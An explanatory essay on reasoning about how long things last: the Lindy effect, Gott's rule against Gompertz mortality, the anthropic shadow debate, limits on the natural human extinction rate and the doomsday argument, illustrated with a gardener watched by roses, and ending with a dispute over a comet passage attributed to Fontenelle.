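Some things do seem to have longer left the older they get. A book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that came out three years ago. The *Lindy effect* is the pattern in which expected remaining life grows in proportion to age. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot described it in 1982 and named it after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen from an anecdote about how long comedians' careers last. The writer Nassim Taleb popularized it in *Antifragile* (2012).

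Strict proportion requires a particular distribution of lifetimes. The average remaining life at age t is the area under the survival curve S beyond t, divided by S(t). If it always equals p times t, then

∫ₜ^∞ S(u) du = p t S(t).

Differentiating both sides gives −S = pS + ptS′, so S′/S = −(1 + 1/p)/t. The only solutions are power laws, in which S(t) is proportional to 1/tᵃ with a = 1 + 1/p. Statisticians call this a *Pareto distribution*. Conversely, if lifetimes follow this distribution, something of age t will last another t/(a − 1) on average.

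With a = 2, the gardener lives another 15,000 days on average, but he has only an even chance of living another 6,200 or so, because a few extremely long lives raise the average. With a = 3, the average falls to 7,500 days. Gott's rule is the case a = 1, where the gardener's average remaining life is infinite, even though he is certain to die and has an even chance of living another 15,000 days.

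Ord shows that a Lindy thing need not grow tougher with age, although Taleb suggests that it does. Suppose many gardeners each have a constant hazard, and those hazards are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The gardeners with high hazards tend to die early, so the survivors are increasingly those with low hazards. Eventually the survival curve for the whole group falls as 1/t, although no single gardener's prospects ever improve. The same holds for one gardener whose constant hazard is unknown. Ord writes that "the change is in the observer, not in the object being observed", because each day the gardener survives is evidence that his hazard is low.

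Average remaining life can equal age even if the gardeners are wearing out. If each one's hazard grows in proportion to his age, and only the rate of wear differs between them, the group's survival curve eventually falls as 1/t², which gives this result. The effect fades if every hazard is above some fixed minimum, and disappears if hazards grow exponentially.

Ord also describes the kind of gardener for whom the roses' conclusion could be justified. If something's hazard falls fast enough with age, its total risk over all future time is finite, and it has a real chance of lasting forever. That chance grows the longer it survives. But a list of days on which the gardener was alive doesn't show that his hazard is falling at all.

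The choice of distribution matters a great deal in the search for other civilizations. Astronomers have argued that the first signal anyone detects will probably be very long-lasting, because such a signal is more likely to be reaching Earth at any given time. Caves accused Gott of leaving out this effect. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, agree with the argument if long-lasting signals are fairly common to begin with. But running a transmitter takes energy, so they expect short signals to be far more common, and they use Lindy's law to describe how the number of signals falls as duration increases. If signals last at least a year and a = 2, a detected signal has a 95% chance of lasting less than 20 years in all.

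### A gardener of 61

The human death rate grows exponentially with age. In 1825 Benjamin Gompertz found this pattern in the Carlisle and Northampton life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. Richmond and Roehner (2015) find in *Predictive implications of Gompertz's law* that the death rate still doubles about every ten years after age 35. It doubles faster in countries where few people die young.

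Suppose the gardener came to the garden at 20, so that he is now 61. The last column of the table starts from the French death rate at age 37 in 2005, 1.1 per thousand a year, and applies Richmond and Roehner's formula for countries with complete records. The rate doubles every seven years or slightly more and reaches about 10 per thousand at 61.

| The gardener lives for at least | Gott's rule, from 41 years in the garden | Gott's rule, from 61 years of life | Gompertz's law |
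|---|---|---|---|
| 10 more years | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 20 more years | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 41 more years | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.007 |
| 61 more years | 0.40 | 0.50 | less than 1 in 100 million |

Gott's rule works well for the next ten years but is badly wrong after that. It gives a man of 61 an even chance of reaching 122, the greatest age anyone is known to have reached. The bottom right-hand figure allows for evidence that the death rate stops rising at the end of life. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) estimates that people past 110 have about a 50% chance of surviving each further year, whatever their age. Even so, living from 110 to 130 would be about as likely as tossing twenty heads in a row.

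Gott would answer that his 95% range is correct, though wide. Based on the gardener's age of 61, it runs from about a year and a half to 2,379 more years, while Gompertz's law gives about two to 38. He compares the two kinds of forecast to a blurry telescope and a sharp one, which can both correctly show where a star is. But someone deciding whether to train a new gardener needs the narrower range that Gompertz's law gives.

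The table also shows that Gott's rule gives two answers for the same man, depending on whether we count from his birth or from his first day at work. The roses count from a third point, their first entry.

### When the record starts late

If the roses' records began when the gardener was already at work, 15,000 days is only his minimum age. Laplace's 5,000 years of sunrises likewise gave only a minimum age for the Sun. Gott's rule gives even odds that the Sun will fail within 5,000 years if we use that record as its age. If we use its real age, 4.6 billion years, the rule gives even odds that it will last another 4.6 billion, which happens to be close to what astronomers expect.

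The years the gardener lived before the roses' record began can also shorten his expected future. A human's risk of dying rises with age, and a gardener who was 50 when the first rose saw him is now 91. If his risk has instead been falling, the missing years mean a longer expected future. If it is constant and the roses already know what it is, those years make no difference. The archive would look the same in all three cases.

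A rose can still apply Gott's rule to the length of the record, but the result is a forecast of when roses will stop watching the gardener, not of when the gardener will die. Gott counts a thing as ended when it stops existing or when nobody is left to observe it, whichever comes first. He won't apply the rule to the universe, because observers appeared only long after it began. A rose can assume she is living at a random moment in the period during which roses watch the gardener, and so give even odds that the watching will end within another 15,000 days. The gardener's death would end it, but so would a frost that killed every rose in the garden.

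## When only survivors can keep the record

Suppose the roses cannot live without their gardener. If he dies, no rose will survive to record it. A rose who reads the archive on day 15,000 will find no record of his death, but no rose in this garden could ever find one. In another garden, a successor is ready to take over, so the roses would survive to record the death. Both gardens may hold the same 15,000 entries, but it isn't obvious that the entries are equally good evidence in both.

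An *observation selection effect* is a bias that arises because only some histories leave anyone to observe them. Under the anthropic principle, which the physicist Brandon Carter stated and named in 1974, people should expect to see only what is compatible with their being there to see it. Azhar and Linnemann (2025), in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, point out that Carter's phrase "our presence as observers" has no single meaning. For the roses, it could mean that some rose exists somewhere, that a rose exists on day 15,000, or that this particular rose exists. Much of the dispute depends on which of these a rose takes for granted before looking at the evidence.

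The gardener has a 74% chance of surviving 15,000 days if the daily hazard is 1 in 50,000, and a 5% chance if it is 1 in 5,000. The record therefore favours the lower hazard by about 15 to 1, and a rose who began with even odds ends up 94% sure of it. Nobody disputes this for the garden with a successor. In the garden without a successor, a rose might take it as given that roses are still alive on day 15,000. She would then be certain to find no death in the archive under either hazard, so 41 years without a death would leave her odds even.

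### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, apply this kind of reasoning to natural disasters. Scientists often estimate the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes by counting past impacts or eruptions. But if an asteroid 100 km across had hit the Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. They argue that such counts therefore underestimate the risk of disasters that would have left no observers, and they call this underestimate the *anthropic shadow*.

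Their simplest model gives a disaster a chance P of happening in some period, and gives people a chance Q of surviving it. In the garden, let P be the chance that the gardener falls gravely ill in a given year, and Q the chance that he recovers. If he is alive at the end of the year, the probability that he was ill during it is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With the paper's figures, P = 1/2 and Q = 1/10, this comes to 1/11. Roses who simply counted illnesses would expect one every eleven years, although the true chance is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q shrinks. Q is zero for a disaster that nobody could survive, and Ćirković and colleagues write that for such disasters "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

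Ćirković and colleagues use this to attack a well-known safety argument. Some physicists had worried that a particle accelerator might trigger *vacuum decay*, in which empty space collapses into a more stable state and destroys everything nearby. Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered in 1983 that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and the Moon with more energy than any accelerator for about 4.5 billion years, and both were still here. Ćirković and colleagues reply that anyone able to look would find the Earth unharmed, however often such disasters happened. They accept that evidence from elsewhere can avoid this problem. For example, astronomers can use what they know about nearby stars to work out that a black hole is unlikely to hit the Earth, without relying on the fact that none has.

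### The rose over the wall

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow makes no difference to estimates of risk. He imagines Jack, who lives on an Earth where any supervolcano might end all life, and Jill, who lives at the same time, safely on Mars. Both know the whole history of the Earth. Only Jill could have discovered that the Earth was dead. But they have the same evidence, except that each knows which of the two they are, and Thomas sees no way for that to bear on how often volcanoes erupt.

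In the garden analogy, Jill corresponds to a rose next door who reads the archive over the wall. She would have been there whatever happened to the gardener, so she can use the ratio of 15 to 1. If Thomas is right, the rose inside the garden can use it too.

In a standard illustration of selection effects, someone fishes with a net whose holes are six inches wide. She catches only big fish, so she can't learn from her catch whether the pond has small ones. In Thomas's version, she knows that the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, so the big holes are themselves evidence that the pond has no small fish. The rose's existence on day 15,000 is evidence in the same way, because a gardener with a high risk of dying would probably have died long before, and the roses would have died with him.

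The illnesses show where the factor of 5.5 goes wrong. Suppose the archive lists four grave illnesses in 41 years, and the roses know that the gardener had a 1 in 10 chance of recovering from each. They want to know whether his yearly chance of falling ill is 1/2 or 1/10. If they take his survival for granted, four illnesses favour 1/2 by about 200 to 1, since survivors tend to have been ill less often than usual. But a gardener with a yearly chance of 1/2 had only about one chance in 44 billion of surviving 41 years, compared with 2% for a gardener with a yearly chance of 1/10. His survival therefore favours 1/10 by about 900 million to 1. Together, the illnesses and his survival favour 1/10 by about 4.5 million to 1, exactly the same ratio as for a coin that landed heads four times in 41 tosses and whose chance of heads was either 1/2 or 1/10.

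Ćirković and colleagues calculate how many illnesses survivors would see if the true chance were already known. The roses have the opposite problem, because they know the number of illnesses and want to estimate the chance. Thomas objects to treating survival as background and leaving it out of the evidence. Ćirković and colleagues reject the inference from survival to a low hazard, because survivors would find themselves alive under any hazard. That is true, but a high hazard makes it much less likely that there are any survivors.

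Selection can still mislead people in ordinary ways. A librarian who collected archives only from gardens that had lasted 15,000 days would learn nothing about the hazard from finding no deaths in them, but she would learn a great deal if she had chosen the gardens on their first day and they had all lasted. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the same logic applies to anything someone might have selected, and that observers need no special theory. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) makes the related point that although nobody could observe a lifeless world, this does not explain why there is any life.

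The choice of method affects estimates of the rate of vacuum decay. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to set an upper limit on this rate without relying on the Earth's survival. If decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it struck. The Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 95% confidence that the average wait for a decay is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas instead uses the fact that no decay has happened here in 13.7 billion years, and gets at least 4.5 billion.

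### Humanity's own record

Humans are in much the same position as the roses without a successor, since nobody would be left to record their extinction. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of humanity to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They compared each rate with a very low one, 1 in 100 million. They regarded a rate as unlikely if it made humanity's survival so far ten times less likely than the low rate did, and as almost impossible if it made survival a million times less likely.

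| Start of the record | Yearly risk probably below | Yearly risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans in Ethiopia, 200,000 years ago | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils in Morocco, 315,000 years ago | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested whether a selection effect could have made these limits too low. A species needs language, writing and science before it can study its own past. If these always took exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species that developed them would have survived at least that long, so a 200,000-year record of survival would be no evidence about the risk.

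The bias is much smaller if the necessary abilities can arise by chance at any time. Suppose they take a million years on average, but species usually die out after a thousand. The few species that acquire them will do so unusually fast, typically in about a thousand years. A species with a 200,000-year record would still have good reason to think its risk was low. In this model, however slowly the abilities arise, the limit of 1 in 14,000 only loosens to about 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The researchers also tried models in which the abilities become more likely over time or need several steps, and found a severe bias only if acquiring the abilities early is almost impossible.

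They find that hard to believe. A species with a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction each year has about a 1 in 485 million chance of lasting 200,000 years (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who thinks humanity was that lucky should also allow some chance that science could have arisen early. There is some evidence for this. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

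Thomas thinks no correction is needed, even if the abilities take a fixed time to develop. The corrected calculation takes as given that humans became able to study their past, so it leaves out what their survival up to that point shows about the risk. Including this evidence gives the original formula again, so his limits are close to those of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also looked at other species. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. These figures fit their limits and depend much less on humans having survived.

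The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. They don't cover nuclear war, which is a recent danger, just as 15,000 safe days are little evidence that a gardener who bought a motorcycle last week will stay safe.

### Rose number 15,000

A rose can also reason from her own number. One rose lives each day, so the rose of day 15,000 is number 15,000. In the garden without a successor, the total number of roses depends on how long the gardener lives. Suppose the rose thinks totals of 20,000 and 2,000,000 are equally likely.

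Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she should reason as if she were drawn at random from all the observers of her kind who ever exist. Her chance of being number 15,000 is 1 in 20,000 if the total is 20,000, and 1 in 2,000,000 if it is 2,000,000. Her position is 100 times as likely under the smaller total, so she is now 99% sure that the gardener will die in 5,000 days. This is the *doomsday argument*. People usually apply it to humanity, taking a person's place in the order of births as evidence that humanity will end sooner than they would otherwise expect. It resembles Gott's rule, but it counts observers instead of years and can start from any prior.

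The argument is harder to dismiss than it looks. If the total is 2,000,000, the argument will mislead the first 20,000 roses who use it, but the other 99% will know from their own numbers that the smaller total is wrong.

The *self-indication assumption* cancels the shift. Under it, the rose treats her own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before she knows her number, the odds shift 100 to 1 toward the larger total, because it includes 100 times as many roses she might have been. When she learns that she is number 15,000, the odds shift 100 to 1 toward the smaller total and are even again. But *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), which takes account of how observers might be spread through the universe, concludes that giving extra weight to large populations does not defeat the doomsday argument, and puts the yearly risk of a global catastrophe above 0.2%.

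Both assumptions have strange consequences. Suppose a rose thinks it equally likely that there are a thousand gardens or a billion, all of similar size. Under the self-indication assumption, she should conclude that a billion is a million times more likely, without looking over the wall. Philosophers call this the problem of the *presumptuous philosopher*. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that the assumption leads us to expect a universe crowded with civilizations, although astronomers have found no sign of any. They have searched for only a small part of the possible signals from the sky, but a defender of the assumption may still need to explain what keeps the number of observers down.

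The main difficulty for the self-sampling assumption is deciding who counts as an observer of the rose's kind. If the tulips keep archives too, it isn't clear whether the rose should count them. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, think this problem is only apparent. They calculate the probability that someone with exactly Alice's memories exists and that Alice is the one selected from the population. They argue that the choice of population doesn't affect the answer as long as the population is large enough for the question. Their method keeps the doomsday shift, though they consider it modest next to other evidence. They also accept that the last human alive could run the argument backwards and should lower her estimate of how many people had lived before her.

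The self-sampling assumption also conflicts with ordinary chances. Suppose the gardener will toss a fair coin tomorrow to decide whether the garden lasts 20,000 days or 2,000,000. Even before the toss, rose number 15,000 should apparently be 99% sure that the garden will have the shorter life. Thomas would keep her at 50%. He thinks people should trust known chances in normal situations, and that everyday reasoning should not depend on how many people a coin toss will bring into existence. That seems better, although he admits it is controversial.

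The choice between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions matters for the shadow because, in the garden without a successor, the hazard affects how many roses there will be. If there is only one garden, the self-sampling assumption reduces the ratio in favor of the lower hazard from 15 to 1 to about 7 to 1. If a great many gardens share the same unknown hazard and the rose counts the roses in all of them, the ratio drops to about 1.5 to 1. This is because about 15 in every million roses live on day 15,000 of their garden under the lower hazard, and about 10 in every million do under the higher one. The self-indication assumption restores 15 to 1 in both cases. A rose who relies on self-sampling alone can therefore get something close to the shadow, but only by counting how many roses there will be, since the lack of an archive from dead gardens does not produce it.

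### The comet passage

Ćirković has also claimed that Fontenelle himself was one of the first to use an observation selection effect. *On the First Anthropic Argument in Astrobiology* (2003) quotes a passage about comets from an English translation of the *Conversations*. The passage explains why comets do not orbit in the same plane as the planets. If they did, the Earth could not avoid them, collisions would be frequent and destructive, and the inhabitants of planets might not survive repeated passages through comets' tails. Ćirković takes the passage to mean that there are many planetary systems, and that only those with tilted comet orbits have inhabitants to wonder about the tilt.

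The attribution is doubtful because Ćirković quotes a London edition of 1767 whose title page advertises "great additions, Extracted from the best modern Authors". The 1760 printing of the same translation already advertised these additions. The translator called himself "a gentleman of the Inner-Temple", and a library catalogue identifies him as William Gardiner.

The comet passage is more likely to be one of the additions, because it does not appear in the French text of the fifth evening, where Fontenelle discusses comets, and does not fit what he says there. He describes comets as planets from neighbouring vortices that cross into ours beyond Saturn, too far away to hit the Earth. Edmond Halley did not publish his table of comet orbits until 1705, and Fontenelle never gave up vortices. In a note to the 1803 edition of Fontenelle, Lalande recalls that Fontenelle, a few years before his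 death, asked him for advice about a new book defending vortices.

Whoever wrote it may not have had a selection effect in mind. The passage could equally mean that God tilted the orbits to keep people safe, but Ćirković contrasts it with that kind of argument from design.
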